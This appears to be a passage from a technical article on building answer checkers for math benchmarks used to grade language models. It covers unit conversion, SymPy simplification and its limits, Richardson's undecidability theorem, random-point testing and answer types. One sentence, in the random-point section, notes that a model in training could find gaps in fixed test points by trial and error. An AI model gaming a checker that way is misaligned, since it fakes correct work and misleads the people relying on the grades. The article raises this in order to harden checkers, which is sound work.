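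The code skips the list for two data sets, including Minerva's set of university science problems. For the others, a builder could at least limit deletion to units that directly follow a number at the end of the answer. That would protect (a+5)(b+2), but not "5 pm".

Number bases cause a similar problem. The NVIDIA grader drops everything after the underscore that introduces a subscript, so it can't tell which base a number is in. If the correct answer is 1011₂ (binary for 11), the grader also accepts 1011₃, which is 31 in decimal.

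Tests of unit handling usually measure only whether a checker accepts correct answers that include units. In Xin's audit, the DeepSeekMath normaliser and one Math-Verify configuration accepted all such answers, and the other Math-Verify configuration accepted half. A checker that removes units without comparing them gets a perfect score on this test. To measure how often such a checker accepts wrong answers, the test would also need pairs that should not match, such as 3 hours and 3 minutes.

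### Converting units

Removing units also makes checkers reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and 0.5π and 90°, as pairs of equal answers that rule-based checkers struggle with. Without units, the first pair becomes 3 and 180, and the second becomes about 1.57 and 90.

The alternative is to keep the unit and convert it, which takes four steps:

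1. Split each answer into a number and a unit.
2. Check that the units measure the same kind of quantity, such as time.
3. Multiply each number by the size of its unit in a common base unit.
4. Compare the results with the usual tolerance.

Three hours are 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 seconds, and 180 minutes are 180 × 60 = 10,800 seconds, so the answers match. Three minutes are 180 seconds, so the wrong answer from the table fails. A degree is π/180 radians, so 90° is 90 × π/180 = 0.5π. MathLive documents a math engine that can test whether two units are compatible. Metres and kilometres are compatible, but metres and seconds are not, and trying to convert between them returns an error. SymPy also has a module for physical units.

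The percentage rule sometimes happens to give the same result as a unit conversion. The Qwen grader accepts "200 cm" for "2 m" because 200 is 100 times 2, and it accepts "200 m" for the same reason. It rejects "2000 m" for "2 km" because the factor is 1,000.

DART-Math reads a bare 20° as 20 but converts sin 20° to sin(20 × π/180), which is useful because SymPy's sine expects radians. A checker that only deletes the degree sign calculates the sine of 20 radians, which is 0.913, instead of sin 20°, which is 0.342. It therefore rejects 0.342 as a match for sin 20°, and also rejects cos 70°, which equals sin 20°.

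To convert units, a checker must first work out what each symbol means, and the letter m can mean metres, minutes, millions or a variable. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes an offset as well as a factor, so 10 °C becomes 10 × 1.8 + 32 = 50 °F. The most common obstacle is that the reference answer has no unit. If the problem asks "How many hours…?" and the problem set lists 3, a checker that sees only the two answers can't tell whether "180 minutes" is right. It needs the question, or a reference answer that someone has rewritten as "3 hours".

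A mixed rule is practical for most problem sets. If both answers have the same unit, or only one has a unit, the checker compares the numbers. If the units differ, it converts them, and if it can't, it rejects the answer or refers it to a second check. When the reference answer is "3 hours", this rule rejects "3 minutes" and accepts "180 minutes". But if the question asked for hours and the reference answer is just "3", the rule still accepts "3 minutes", so reference answers need units wherever a model could plausibly choose a different unit.

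## Comparing formulas by simplifying their difference

Many answers contain variables, so a checker can't just calculate two numbers and see how close they are. For these answers the standard test is the subtract-and-simplify comparison from the first section, which has three steps:

1. Subtract the reference answer from the given answer.
2. Call SymPy's `simplify` function on the difference.
3. Accept the answer if the result is 0.

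If the reference answer is (x + 1)² and a model answers x² + 2x + 1, the difference simplifies to 0 and the answer passes. If the model gets a sign wrong and answers x² − 2x + 1, the difference is −4x and the answer fails.

### What simplify does

`simplify` tries many strategies, such as canceling common factors, applying trigonometric identities and combining logarithms, and tends to return results with fewer operations. The SymPy tutorial describes it as entirely heuristic, with no guarantees about its output. More specialized functions do offer guarantees. For example, `factor` always splits a polynomial with rational coefficients into factors that can't be split further. According to SymPy's reference chapter on simplification (*简化* in the Chinese edition), the strategies behind `simplify` may change in later versions. The same checker could therefore give different verdicts after an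 update, so it helps to log the SymPy version.

A non-zero result can mean that the answers differ, as with −4x, or that SymPy failed to simplify the difference to 0. The test marks the answer wrong in both cases. SymPy's *Gotchas* recommends the method for most common expressions but calls it "not infallible", and mathematicians have proved that no method works for all formulas. Sometimes the cause is a bug. In *unable to simplify a rather simple expression* (Meurer, 2018), a SymPy developer traced one failure to a bug in `factor`. The user had noticed it only because Mathematica, a commercial algebra system, gave a simpler result.

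A result of 0 is much better evidence, although `simplify` can ignore isolated points where a formula is undefined. It reduces (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, but the fraction has no value at x = 1, so a checker will accept either expression in place of the other. This is harmless for most problems, but not for one that asks where the function is defined.

### A second test that can answer "don't know"

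SymPy's *Development Tips* suggests calling `equals(0)` when `simplify` fails to reduce a suspected zero. In SymPy 1.14.0, `equals` returns True, False or, if it can't decide, None. The tutorial describes it as a numerical test at random points, but the code in SymPy does more than that:

1. It simplifies the difference and returns True if the result is 0.
2. If the difference contains variables, it sets them to 0, then to 1, then to random real and complex numbers. If the results differ, the difference can't be zero everywhere, so it returns False.
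3. It differentiates the difference as a further check on whether it varies.
4. If the difference is a number, it calculates an approximation and returns False if this is clearly not zero.
5. If the approximation looks like zero, it tries to prove that the number is exactly zero.

If none of these steps settles the question, `equals` returns None. Getting zero at every random point is not enough for it to return True. That requires a successful simplification or a proof, so a True is strong evidence that the two formulas are equal.

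Python treats `None` as false in an `if` statement, so a checker that contains `if given.equals(reference):` will reject every undecided answer without recording that it was undecided. `equals` also calls `simplify`, so it needs a time limit too.

### Square roots and other radicals

Simple radicals rarely cause trouble. SymPy takes square factors out of a root when it builds the expression, so √76 becomes 2√19. The first section's (2 + √76)/2 and 1 + √19 should therefore match even before the checker calls `simplify`.

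The same is true of rational exponents. The number 1/∛4 is 4^(−1/3), which equals 2^(−2/3) because 4 is 2². SymPy converts both 1/∛4 and 2^(−2/3) to the same form, ∛2/2.

This works only if SymPy receives exact fractions. According to SymPy's documentation, Python evaluates `1/2` to 0.5 before SymPy receives it. Python also evaluates `2**(-2/3)` to a decimal, about 0.62996, and subtracting this from the exact number may leave a tiny remainder instead of 0. A checker avoids the problem by giving SymPy's parser the whole answer as text.

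Nested radicals, which are roots inside other roots, are harder. Landau (1994), in *How to Tangle with a Nested Radical*, gives √(5 + 2√6) = √2 + √3 as an identity that people must have known for centuries. Squaring the right side confirms it:

(√2 + √3)² = 2 + 2√6 + 3 = 5 + 2√6

Going from left to right is called denesting. For a root of the form √(a + b√r) with positive a and b, the method in SymPy's `sqrtdenest` function first calculates d = √(a² − b²r). If d is rational, the result is

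√((a + d)/2) + √((a − d)/2).

Here a = 5, b = 2 and r = 6, so d = √(25 − 24) = 1, and the formula gives √3 + √2.

`simplify` isn't guaranteed to denest square roots, so the standard test may leave the difference unchanged and reject a correct answer. In *Simplification question* (Meurer, 2014), calling `sqrtdenest` directly reduced a user's expression to 2. A checker can call `sqrtdenest` on the difference before simplifying.

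`equals` can prove the identity in another way. It picks a simple root in the difference, such as √6, and treats it as an unknown s:

√(5 + 2s) − √2 − √3 = 0

Moving √2 + √3 to the right side and squaring both sides gives 5 + 2s = 5 + 2√6, so s = √6. This is the root that s replaced, so the original difference is zero.

If this fails, `equals` calculates the minimal polynomial of the difference. A number's minimal polynomial is the lowest-degree polynomial with rational coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1 that has the number as a root. For √2 + √3 it is x⁴ − 10x² + 1, which comes from squaring x² − 5 = 2√6. The minimal polynomial of 0 is x, and no other number has it, so `equals` returns True if it gets x and False otherwise. Comparing the minimal polynomials of the two answers would not work, because different numbers can have the same one. For example, √3 − √2 also has x⁴ − 10x²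 + 1.

`sqrtdenest` works on square roots, but cube roots can be nested too. Landau lists identities by the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, including

∛(∛2 − 1) = ∛(1/9) − ∛(2/9) + ∛(4/9).

*Simplification of nested radicals* (Landau, 1992) presented the first general algorithms for simplifying nested radicals, but they compute with all the roots of a polynomial, which can be a large calculation. A checker already has both answers, so it only needs to prove them equal, not find the simpler form. SymPy's tests check that `equals` can do this for several nested radicals. One test expands (3 + ∛3)³, takes the cube root, and checks that the result equals 3 + ∛3.

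These proofs matter because different radicals can be very close. For example, 100√10 is about 316.2278 and 3√11111 is about 316.2262. A numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ treats them as equal, while `equals` can distinguish them.

### Trigonometric identities

SymPy handles common identities well. It simplifies sin 2x − 2 sin x cos x to 0, and its tutorial uses `equals` to show that cos²x − sin²x is cos 2x. If `simplify` misses an identity, a checker can call `trigsimp`. According to SymPy's documentation, that function's experimental `groebner` method may simplify further than the default.

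Many checkers never reach the simplification step, however. The grader from cobi-inc puts the two answers into one string and counts its distinct letters, ignoring "sqrt" and "frac". If there are more than two, it skips SymPy and accepts the answer only if the cleaned texts match. According to a comment in the code, the aim is to exclude unknown text and functions of more than two variables. But sin(x) contains four distinct letters, and "log", "tan" and 2·pi·r contain three each. The grader therefore can't match sin 2x with 2 sin x cos x, although SymPy could do it easily.

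Two correct antiderivatives (results of indefinite integration) of the same function can differ by a constant. For example, sin²x and −½ cos 2x are both antiderivatives of sin 2x. Since cos 2x = 1 − 2 sin²x, the second equals sin²x − ½, so their difference simplifies to ½ instead of 0 and the standard test rejects a correct answer. For these problems, a checker should test whether the difference is constant, which SymPy's `is_constant` function does. It should not use this test for other problems, because it would accept x + 1 when the correct answer is x.

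### Logarithms in different bases

One response may give log₂ 3 and another log₄ 9. To compare them, a checker can convert both to natural logarithms:

log₄ 9 = ln 9 / ln 4 = (2 ln 3) / (2 ln 2) = ln 3 / ln 2 = log₂ 3

The important step is to rewrite ln 9 as 2 ln 3 and ln 4 as 2 ln 2. SymPy's `expand_log` does this, and `simplify` should reach 0 if it expands the logarithms. If it doesn't, `equals` is unlikely to help, because it can prove equality only for algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with rational coefficients), and log₂ 3 isn't one. `equals` can still return False if two logarithms clearly differ, but it returns None if they are equal and `simplify` hasn't reduced their difference to 0. A builder can then compare both numbers to 50 digits, which doesn't prove they are equal but makes a false match very unlikely.

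A checker can also use the wrong base for a logarithm. SymPy's `log` is the natural logarithm, so it evaluates log(100) to about 4.605. If a plain-text answer of log(100) uses base 10, as school textbooks often do, the checker will reject it when the reference answer is 2.

### Negative numbers and assumptions on variables

Many familiar rules for roots and logarithms hold only for positive numbers. SymPy allows variables to be complex unless the user specifies otherwise, so it doesn't apply these rules by default. This avoids invalid simplifications, but it makes a checker reject answers that a teacher would accept.

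The cube root of −8 is an example. In school it is −2, because (−2)³ = −8. But −8 has three complex cube roots, and SymPy picks the one with the smallest positive angle. It writes −8 as 8 at an angle of 180°, takes the cube root of 8 and divides the angle by 3:

2 (cos 60° + i sin 60°) = 2 (½ + i√3/2) = 1 + √3·i

If the reference answer is ∛(−8) and a model answers −2, SymPy computes the difference as −3 − √3·i because it takes the cube root to be 1 + √3·i. The checker therefore rejects −2 and would accept 1 + √3·i. Using both `simplify` and `equals` doesn't help, since both correctly find that the difference isn't zero. For problems about real numbers, the checker has to interpret odd roots as real, for example by using SymPy's `real_root` function.

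The square root of x² raises a similar question. If x = −3, then √(x²) = √9 = 3, which is not x. Whether two formulas match therefore depends on which values the variables can take:

| Pair | Equal for all complex values? | For all real values? | For all positive values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(x²) and x | No | No | Yes |
| √(x²) and \|x\| | No | Yes | Yes |
| √x · √y and √(xy) | No | No | Yes |
| ln x + ln y and ln(xy) | No | No | Yes |

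For the last pair, x = y = −1 is a counterexample. SymPy evaluates ln(−1) to πi, so ln x + ln y is 2πi, but ln(xy) is ln 1 = 0.

In *Assume positive under the square root* (Royik, 2025), a user asked how to get SymPy to simplify √(x²) to x, and the reply was to declare x positive with `symbols('x', positive=True)`. In SymPy, such a declaration is called an assumption. A parser usually creates variables without assumptions, because the answer's text doesn't include any.

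Without assumptions, `equals` can give different results for the same pair of formulas. To compare √(x²) with x, it tries 0 and 1, where they agree, and then random points. If a point is negative, it returns False. If the formulas agree at every point it tries, it can return None. A checker that sends only undecided answers to a second check may therefore treat the same answer differently on different runs.

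The result of SymPy's `equals` can depend on what is assumed about a variable. One of SymPy's own tests compares two antiderivatives of x√(1 + 2x), which agree when x is positive but differ by 7√2/120 at x = −¼. `equals` returns None when x has no declared assumptions and True when x is declared positive.

Adding assumptions has its own trap. SymPy 1.11.1 treats two variables with the same name but different assumptions as different objects. If a builder declares x positive in only one answer, even x − x won't cancel. The `posify` function, which makes variables of unknown sign positive, can cause the same problem because it creates new variables each time. Subtracting first avoids this:

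```
from sympy import posify

def same_formula(given, reference):
    difference, _ = posify(given - reference)
    return difference.equals(0)   # True, False or None
```

Assuming that all variables are positive should make the checker accept ln(xy) for ln x + ln y, but it also makes it accept x for |x|, which is wrong if the problem is about absolute values. A safer rule is to test without assumptions first, and then assume positive variables only if neither answer contains an absolute value and the problem doesn't involve negative numbers. Even this rule doesn't fix every root, because the value under the root in ∛(a − b) can be negative when a and b are both positive.

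### Variable names and letters with a fixed meaning

If a problem asks for the general form of an odd number, 2n + 1 and 2k + 1 are both correct, but their difference, 2k − 2n, does not simplify to zero, so the test rejects a correct answer. SymPy's `dummy_eq` function is meant for such comparisons, but in its documented examples one of the variables is a placeholder that the programmer has created, while the letters in a parsed answer are ordinary variables.

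A checker could instead rename the variable when each answer has exactly one. This accepts 2k + 1, but it also accepts πd² for the area πr² of a circle, which is four times too large if d is the diameter. With several variables, renaming them freely would also accept a − b for b − a. Renaming is safe only where the person answering can choose the letter, as with n above or the constant C in an antiderivative.

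Some letters already have a meaning in SymPy. According to the reference for SymPy 1.11.1, its plain-text reader, `sympify`, treats E, I, N, O, Q and S as built-in names. It turns most other letters into variables, including lowercase e and i:

| Text | How `sympify` reads the letter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I²R | I is √−1 | The power in a resistor becomes −R, so the wrong answer −R passes |
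| O + 1 | O is notation for the remainder of a series | SymPy raises an error |
| e^x | e is a variable | The answer doesn't match exp(x) |
| (1 + i)² | i is a variable | The answer doesn't match 2i |

Reading lowercase i as √−1 fixes the last row but causes errors when i is an index. If the correct formula for the i-th term of a sequence is i² + i, the checker reads it as −1 + i, so it accepts the wrong formula i − 1. Hugging Face lists i among the complex-number notations that Math-Verify handles, so Math-Verify users should watch for this error in sequence problems.

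To avoid these errors, a builder can give `sympify` a dictionary that specifies what each letter means. SymPy includes one, `_clash1`, that turns all six capitals into variables. A separate dictionary for each problem would be better, since `I` can be a current in one problem and √−1 in the next. The meaning is often unclear from the reference answer alone, so whoever prepares the problem set should use the question to determine what each letter means and record it.

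## What no checker can decide, and what it can

SymPy's `simplify` relies on heuristics, but even a better program could not recognize every pair of equal formulas. The mathematician Daniel Richardson proved this in 1968, even for formulas that use only a few familiar functions. However, most answers to school and contest problems fall outside his theorem.

### Richardson's theorem

Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, lists what the formulas may contain:

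- the rational numbers, π and ln 2
- a single variable, x
- addition, multiplication and composition, which means putting one formula inside another, as in sin(eˣ)
- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions

No algorithm can decide for every such formula whether it is zero for all real x. Two answers are equal when their difference is zero, so no checker can decide equality for all pairs of these formulas.

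Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, defines this as a family of yes-or-no questions for which no algorithm always stops with the correct answer. A single question can't be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. So the theorem rules out a single program that works for every pair of answers, but doesn't rule out a correct program for any particular pair.

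### Why no algorithm can exist

The proof turns Hilbert's tenth problem, a question about integers, into a question about formulas. The problem asks for a way to tell whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation. A program can try integers one after another, and it will eventually find a solution if there is one. But a search that hasn't found a solution yet doesn't show that none exists. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive integers, for example, has x = 1,766,319,049.

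Now write the equation as p = 0. With one unknown, a simplified version of Poonen's construction is

g(x) = −2 + 4p(x)² + 10 sin²(πx).

The sine term is zero when x is an integer and positive otherwise. Two small equations show how g behaves:

- **x² − 4 = 0** has the integer solution x = 2. There p and the sine term are both zero, so g(2) = −2.
- **x² − 2 = 0** has no integer solution. If x is an integer, p is a non-zero integer, so 4p² is at least 4 and g is at least 2. At x = √2, p is zero, but the sine term brings g up to about 7.3. In fact, g stays above 1 everywhere.

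With several unknowns, g has a sine term for each one, and a polynomial replaces the factor 10. This polynomial grows fast enough to keep g above 1 except very close to an integer solution. So g is above 1 everywhere exactly when the equation has no integer solution.

The last step is to compare |g − 1| with g − 1. If the equation has no solution, g − 1 is always positive, so |g − 1| − (g − 1) is zero everywhere. If it has a solution, g is −2 at that point, and the difference is |−3| − (−3) = 6. A checker that could always tell whether |g − 1| and g − 1 are the same function could therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible. Poonen makes the same point about automatic homework graders, which can't always decide whether |f| and f are the same function.

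So far g may have many variables, while Richardson's theorem allows only x. Poonen replaces the variables with x sin x, x sin x³, x sin x⁵ and so on. As x runs through the real numbers, the point with these coordinates comes as close as you like to every point in space. Since g is continuous, if it drops to −2 somewhere, the new formula in x drops below −1 somewhere.

### How few functions are enough

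Richardson published his proof before Matiyasevich's 1970 result. According to Poonen, Richardson had to start from equations with unknowns in the exponents, which mathematicians already knew to be undecidable. This is probably why his list includes the exponential function and ln 2, since 2ˣ is e^(x ln 2). B. F. Caviness later observed that Matiyasevich's result makes both unnecessary.

Paul Wang extended the theorem in 1974, showing that no algorithm can decide whether such a formula is zero for at least one x, or whether an improper integral converges. In *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* (2003), Laczkovich considered functions built without π, using only sums and products of integers, x, sin xⁿ and sin(x · sin xⁿ). He proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a function has a root or a positive value. The nested sines seem to matter,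 because Laczkovich found in *Elementary functions* that if cos xⁿ replaces them, an algorithm can decide whether there is a root in a given interval. That result assumes an unproved conjecture by Stephen Schanuel that also matters for constants.

According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of the field, without the absolute value Richardson's argument shows that no algorithm can decide whether a given formula is ever negative. Adding |x| extends this to whether the formula is zero everywhere. His decision to include the absolute value was a bit controversial at the time.

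The reason is that |g − 1| − (g − 1) can be zero over long stretches and positive in a tiny region around a solution. A formula built only from polynomials, sines and exponentials can't do this, because if it is zero on a whole interval, it is zero everywhere. But banning absolute value signs from answers wouldn't get around the theorem if they can still contain square roots, because √(x²) equals |x| for real x.

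### Constants are easier than functions

The theorem concerns functions of a variable, so its proof doesn't apply to log₂ 3 − log₄ 9, which contains no variable. People sometimes misread the theorem as a proof that no program can decide whether two real numbers are equal.

Richardson went on to develop a zero test for constants. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, describe a version for numbers built from rational numbers with the four arithmetic operations, roots, exponentials and logarithms. It also covers sines and cosines, which can be written with complex exponentials. The procedure runs two searches side by side:

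1. It calculates the number to more and more digits. If the result is clearly away from zero, the number is not zero.
2. It looks for relations with integer coefficients among the logarithms and exponents, and uses each one to remove a logarithm or exponential. If everything then cancels, the number is zero.

The value of log₄ 9 − log₂ 3 is zero, so calculating its digits will never settle the question. The other search finds that ln 4 = 2 ln 2 and ln 9 = 2 ln 3, which it can prove from 4 = 2² and 9 = 3². The difference then cancels to zero whatever the values of ln 2 and ln 3 are.

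The procedure would run forever on a number that happened to be zero with no relation behind it. Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would rule this out. The conjecture uses two technical terms. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if multiplying each by a rational number and adding the results gives zero only when every multiplier is zero. They are algebraically independent if no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients gives zero when you put them in.

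Schanuel's conjecture is that if k complex numbers β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least k of the 2k numbers β₁, …, βₖ, e^β₁, …, e^βₖ are algebraically independent.

The numbers 1 and iπ are linearly independent over the rationals, and their exponentials are e and −1. Schanuel's conjecture implies that at least two of these four numbers are algebraically independent. Those two must be e and iπ, because 1 and −1 are rational, so if the conjecture is true, no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects e and π. Karimov and colleagues note that mathematicians haven't proved even this special case. Poonen notes that there is also no proven method for deciding which rational numbers r, s and t make e^(eʳ) + eˢ + t equal zero.

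Schanuel's conjecture was still open in October 2026, when Kojelis and Lutz, in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, called it a famous unsolved problem. Karimov and colleagues report that most experts think it is true but very hard to prove.

The conjecture's status hardly matters for an answer checker. Only the guarantee that the procedure stops depends on the conjecture, and any verdict the procedure gives is correct. A checker needs a time limit anyway, so a counterexample could make it time out but never return a wrong verdict. *What is a closed-form number?* accordingly treats the zero problem for such constants as more or less solved in practice.

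According to *Calcium* (2020), which describes a library for exact calculation with real and complex numbers, no one appears to have fully implemented Richardson's procedure. Calcium's version, for example, finds relations among logarithms and exponentials but doesn't handle every combination of roots.

### What a program can always decide

Many kinds of answer have an exact test that always finishes, given enough time and memory:

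| Kind of answer | Example of an equal pair | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials with rational coefficients | (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 | Expand the difference and check that every coefficient is 0 |
| Quotients of such polynomials | 1/x − 1/(x + 1) and 1/(x² + x) | Put the difference over a common denominator and expand the numerator |
| Algebraic numbers | √(5 + 2√6) and √2 + √3 | Find the minimal polynomial of the difference |
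| Polynomials in sin x and cos x | cos 2x and cos²x − sin²x | Expand multiple angles, replace sin²x with 1 − cos²x, and compare coefficients |
| Real formulas with roots and absolute values | √(x²) and \|x\| | Tarski's procedure |

The test for sines and cosines is compatible with Richardson's theorem. Replacing sin²x with 1 − cos²x puts every formula the test covers in the form A + B sin x, where A and B are polynomials in cos x. The formula is zero everywhere only if all coefficients of A and B are 0. In the example, both sides become 2 cos²x − 1.

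Alfred Tarski's procedure decides any statement about real numbers that combines polynomial equations and inequalities, with rational or algebraic coefficients, using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". To compare √(x²) with |x|, a program calls the root y and defines it by y ≥ 0 and y² = x². The procedure then confirms that, for every such x and y, y equals x when x is at least 0 and −x when x is negative. It also shows that y does not always equal x.

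Absolute values and roots are therefore no obstacle on their own. Combining them with sine creates the obstacle, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, so a formula about real numbers can encode an equation about integers. The real exponential function has no such pattern of zeros. Poonen reports that Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie extended Tarski's result to formulas that include the exponential function, again assuming Schanuel's conjecture.

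Tarski's general procedure can be very slow, but a checker seldom needs it. For polynomials and their quotients, SymPy's `expand` and `cancel` are enough.

### What calculating more digits can prove

A program can prove that two numbers differ by calculating both and showing that the gap between them is larger than a known limit on the combined rounding error. If the two results agree to every digit calculated, the numbers may be equal or just very close.

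A famous example is

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

At 29 significant digits, e^(π√163) rounds to the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744. At 30 digits it differs from that integer by one unit in the last place, which could still be a rounding error, so a careful test needs more than 30. Python's standard floats have about 16.

No fixed number of digits is always enough to tell two numbers apart. *Calcium* gives the example of exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never exactly 1. For N = 5, it differs from 1 by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶⁵, so a 50-digit comparison would treat the two as equal. For N = 10, the difference appears only after more than 9,500 decimal places. No sensible problem has such an answer, so a 50-digit comparison remains a good last resort for logarithms and exponentials.

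Digits can prove that two answers are equal if we also know how close to zero a non-zero difference could be. Suppose the difference is a + b√2, where a and b are integers. Multiplying it by a − b√2 gives a² − 2b², which is a non-zero integer unless a and b are both 0. So if a + b√2 is not zero, its size is at least 1/|a − b√2|. For 99 − 70√2, this limit is 1/(99 + 70√2), or about 0.00505. If the digits showed that the difference was smaller than that, it would have to be zero. Its actual value is exactly at the limit, because 99² − 2 × 70² = 1. Similar limits exist for all algebraic numbers, but they can require a great many digits.

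### Testing formulas at random points

For formulas with variables, a checker can compare values at random points, as SymPy's `equals` does in one of its steps. Different values show that the formulas are not equivalent, but matching values could be a coincidence, so judging them equivalent requires an estimate of how likely that is.

For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a limit. Let d be the degree of the difference between the two formulas, and let S be a finite set of numbers from which the checker picks a value for each variable independently and at random. If the difference is not the zero polynomial, the chance that it is zero at the chosen point is at most

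d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of values in S. With one variable, this is because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d values in S can give a false match. With several variables there may be infinitely many roots, but the same limit holds. The polynomial xy, for example, has degree 2 and is zero whenever x or y is 0. If S contains the integers from 0 to 999,999, that happens with a probability just under 2 in a million.

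For degree 20 and a million values, the limit is 20/1,000,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per trial. Three independent trials reduce it to 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. In SymPy, the test for polynomials with rational coefficients is short:

```
from random import randrange

def probably_equal(given, reference, variables, trials=3):
    difference = given - reference
    for _ in range(trials):
        point = {v: randrange(10**6) for v in variables}
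        if difference.subs(point) != 0:
            return False      # certainly different
    return True               # almost certainly equal
```

This test never rejects equal polynomials, because SymPy calculates with exact integers and fractions. It can also be much faster than expanding, since a product of 50 brackets is easy to evaluate at a point but may have a huge number of terms when multiplied out.

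The lemma doesn't cover functions in general. Richardson's |g − 1| − (g − 1) may be non-zero only in a tiny region far from any point a checker would try, and no one can calculate in advance how far to look.

### Random points in homework software

Homework systems used this method long before anyone graded language models. WeBWorK's *Setting the Domain for Answer Checking* explains that the system compares a student's formula with the instructor's at random points in an interval. The instructor can change the interval or list the points. For √(x − a), where a is a whole number from 2 to 5, the example code draws points between a + 1 and a + 4 so that the number under the root is never negative.

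WeBWorK calculates with rounded decimals and accepts small differences, so the Schwartz–Zippel limit doesn't carry over. Its users have reported several kinds of error:

- **Too few usable points.** In *comparing MathObjects Formulas (problem generating test points)*, Boshuck reports that WeBWorK rejected 6/(2√(6x)), the correct derivative of √(6x), because it couldn't generate enough valid points. The random points probably included too many negative numbers. The same problem worked with a different random seed.
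- **Points that are too small.** Seeburger, in *Issue with tolerance on answer checking*, found that WeBWorK accepted 1000 when the right answer was 0.1(10000 + x). At x = 2 the right answer is 1000.2, only 0.02% more. Adding a test point seemed to fix it.
- **Variables that depend on each other.** On the circle x² + y² = 1, the slope is −x/y. A student may also write xy/(x² − 1), which is the same because x² − 1 = −y². If the system picks x and y independently, the point is almost never on the circle, and a correct answer fails. A contributor to *WeBWorK debugging* solved this by testing at the points (cos t, sin t).

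An exact test would have avoided Seeburger's error. The two answers differ by 0.1x, which is zero only at x = 0, so evaluating them exactly at a random integer from a set of a million would show the difference with a probability of 999,999 in a million.

Fixed test points are riskier than random ones. WebAssign's *Default Values and Tolerance for Symbolic Evaluation* lists three default values for each variable, about 0.123, 0.346 and 0.890. All three are positive, so |x| and x pass as equal. A student who knows the values could take the correct answer, add a polynomial that is zero at all three, and still pass. A model in training could find such a gap by trial and error, which is a good reason to draw new points for every comparison.

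### How much undecidability matters in practice

Undecidability probably explains very few of the errors that answer checkers make. The answers to most school and contest problems are integers, fractions, roots, polynomials or simple trigonometric formulas, all of which have exact equality tests. Checkers reject some correct plane equations, midpoints and nested radicals, even though equivalence is decidable for all of them. WeBWorK's three errors also involve decidable formulas.

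Even many university-level answers are easy to check in theory. A typical solution of a differential equation, such as e^(−t) sin 2t, is a sum of terms made from powers of t, exponentials, sines and cosines. To compare two such answers, a program can subtract one from the other, rewrite the sines and cosines as complex exponentials, collect matching terms and check that each total is zero. It can do this exactly if the numbers in the exponents and coefficients are algebraic.

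If a checker rejects √2 + √3 when the reference answer is √(5 + 2√6), it is because the checker stopped at `simplify` when an exact test was available. Richardson's theorem doesn't explain the error. A builder can fix many such cases by identifying the kind of formula first and choosing the test for it. For everything else, the theorem means that a checker that must always answer yes or no will sometimes have to guess, so it needs a way to return "undecided".

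## Comparing sets, intervals and several solutions

Intervals, points, lists of solutions and equations each need their own comparison, so a checker has to know the type of an answer before it can judge it. The first section gave two readings of (1, 2), as a point and as an interval. It can also be a list of solutions, and the right verdict on other answers depends on the reading:

| Type | Meaning of (1, 2) | Also correct | Wrong |
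|---|---|---|---|
| Point | x = 1 and y = 2 | (1.0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Open interval | All numbers between 1 and 2, without the ends | 1 < x < 2 | [1, 2] |
| List of solutions | The two values 1 and 2 | 2, 1 | 1 |

A checker that parses an answer as the wrong type can accept a wrong answer. SymPy turns an interval whose left end is larger than its right end into the empty set. If a checker parses the points (5, 3) and (7, 2) as open intervals, both become the empty set, and the checker marks them as equal.

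### Choosing a type before a test

MARIO Eval, the 2024 grading toolkit by Zhang and colleagues, has ten types, among them real numbers, sets, intervals, vectors, equations and inequalities, plus a category for everything else. It works in up to four steps:

1. Simple rules guess the type from the text of the two answers. An answer that starts with the LaTeX command for a matrix is a matrix, for example.
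2. The program runs the test for that type. Real numbers and formulas have basic tests, and the tests for other types can take an answer apart and apply the basic tests to the pieces.
3. If the test fails or crashes, a language model can read the question and the reference answer and name the type. The program then runs the test for the new type.
4. If that test crashes too, the language model compares the answers itself.

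The type of an answer is often clear only from the question. One of the toolkit's test problems asks for a union of sets and has the reference answer "2, 3, 5". The model answered "5, 3, 2", which is correct because the elements of a set have no order. Another problem asks for the cylindrical coordinates of a point. The answer is (√2, 7π/4, −6), and swapping two entries would give a different point.

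On 5,000 MATH problems, the toolkit's verdicts agreed with human ones 97.2% of the time with rules alone, 97.9% when GPT-3.5 Turbo could choose the type, and 98.6% when it could also compare answers. On 385 problems from Chinese university entrance exams, letting the model compare answers lowered agreement slightly, from 97.3% to 97.0%, or about one problem. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model would add.

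The toolkit consults the language model only after the rules reject an answer. If the rules mistake a point for a set and accept (2, 1) for (1, 2), no later step corrects the error, so a better model wouldn't help. A builder who worries about false positives should determine the answer's type before comparing anything.

Homework software leaves this choice to the person who writes the question. Wiris' *Example 2*, from the documentation of a quiz tool, explains that lists must match in order unless the question writer chooses to compare them as sets. A problem set for language models could similarly store a type, such as list or set, with each reference answer. Someone would have to read each question once to choose the type, which every later comparison could then use.

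### Causes of wrongly rejected answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected about 87,000 answers that the checker from the PRIME project had rejected but two language models had both judged correct. They sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subclasses:

| Class | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | `\frac{32}{9}` | `\dfrac{32}{9}` |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
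| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
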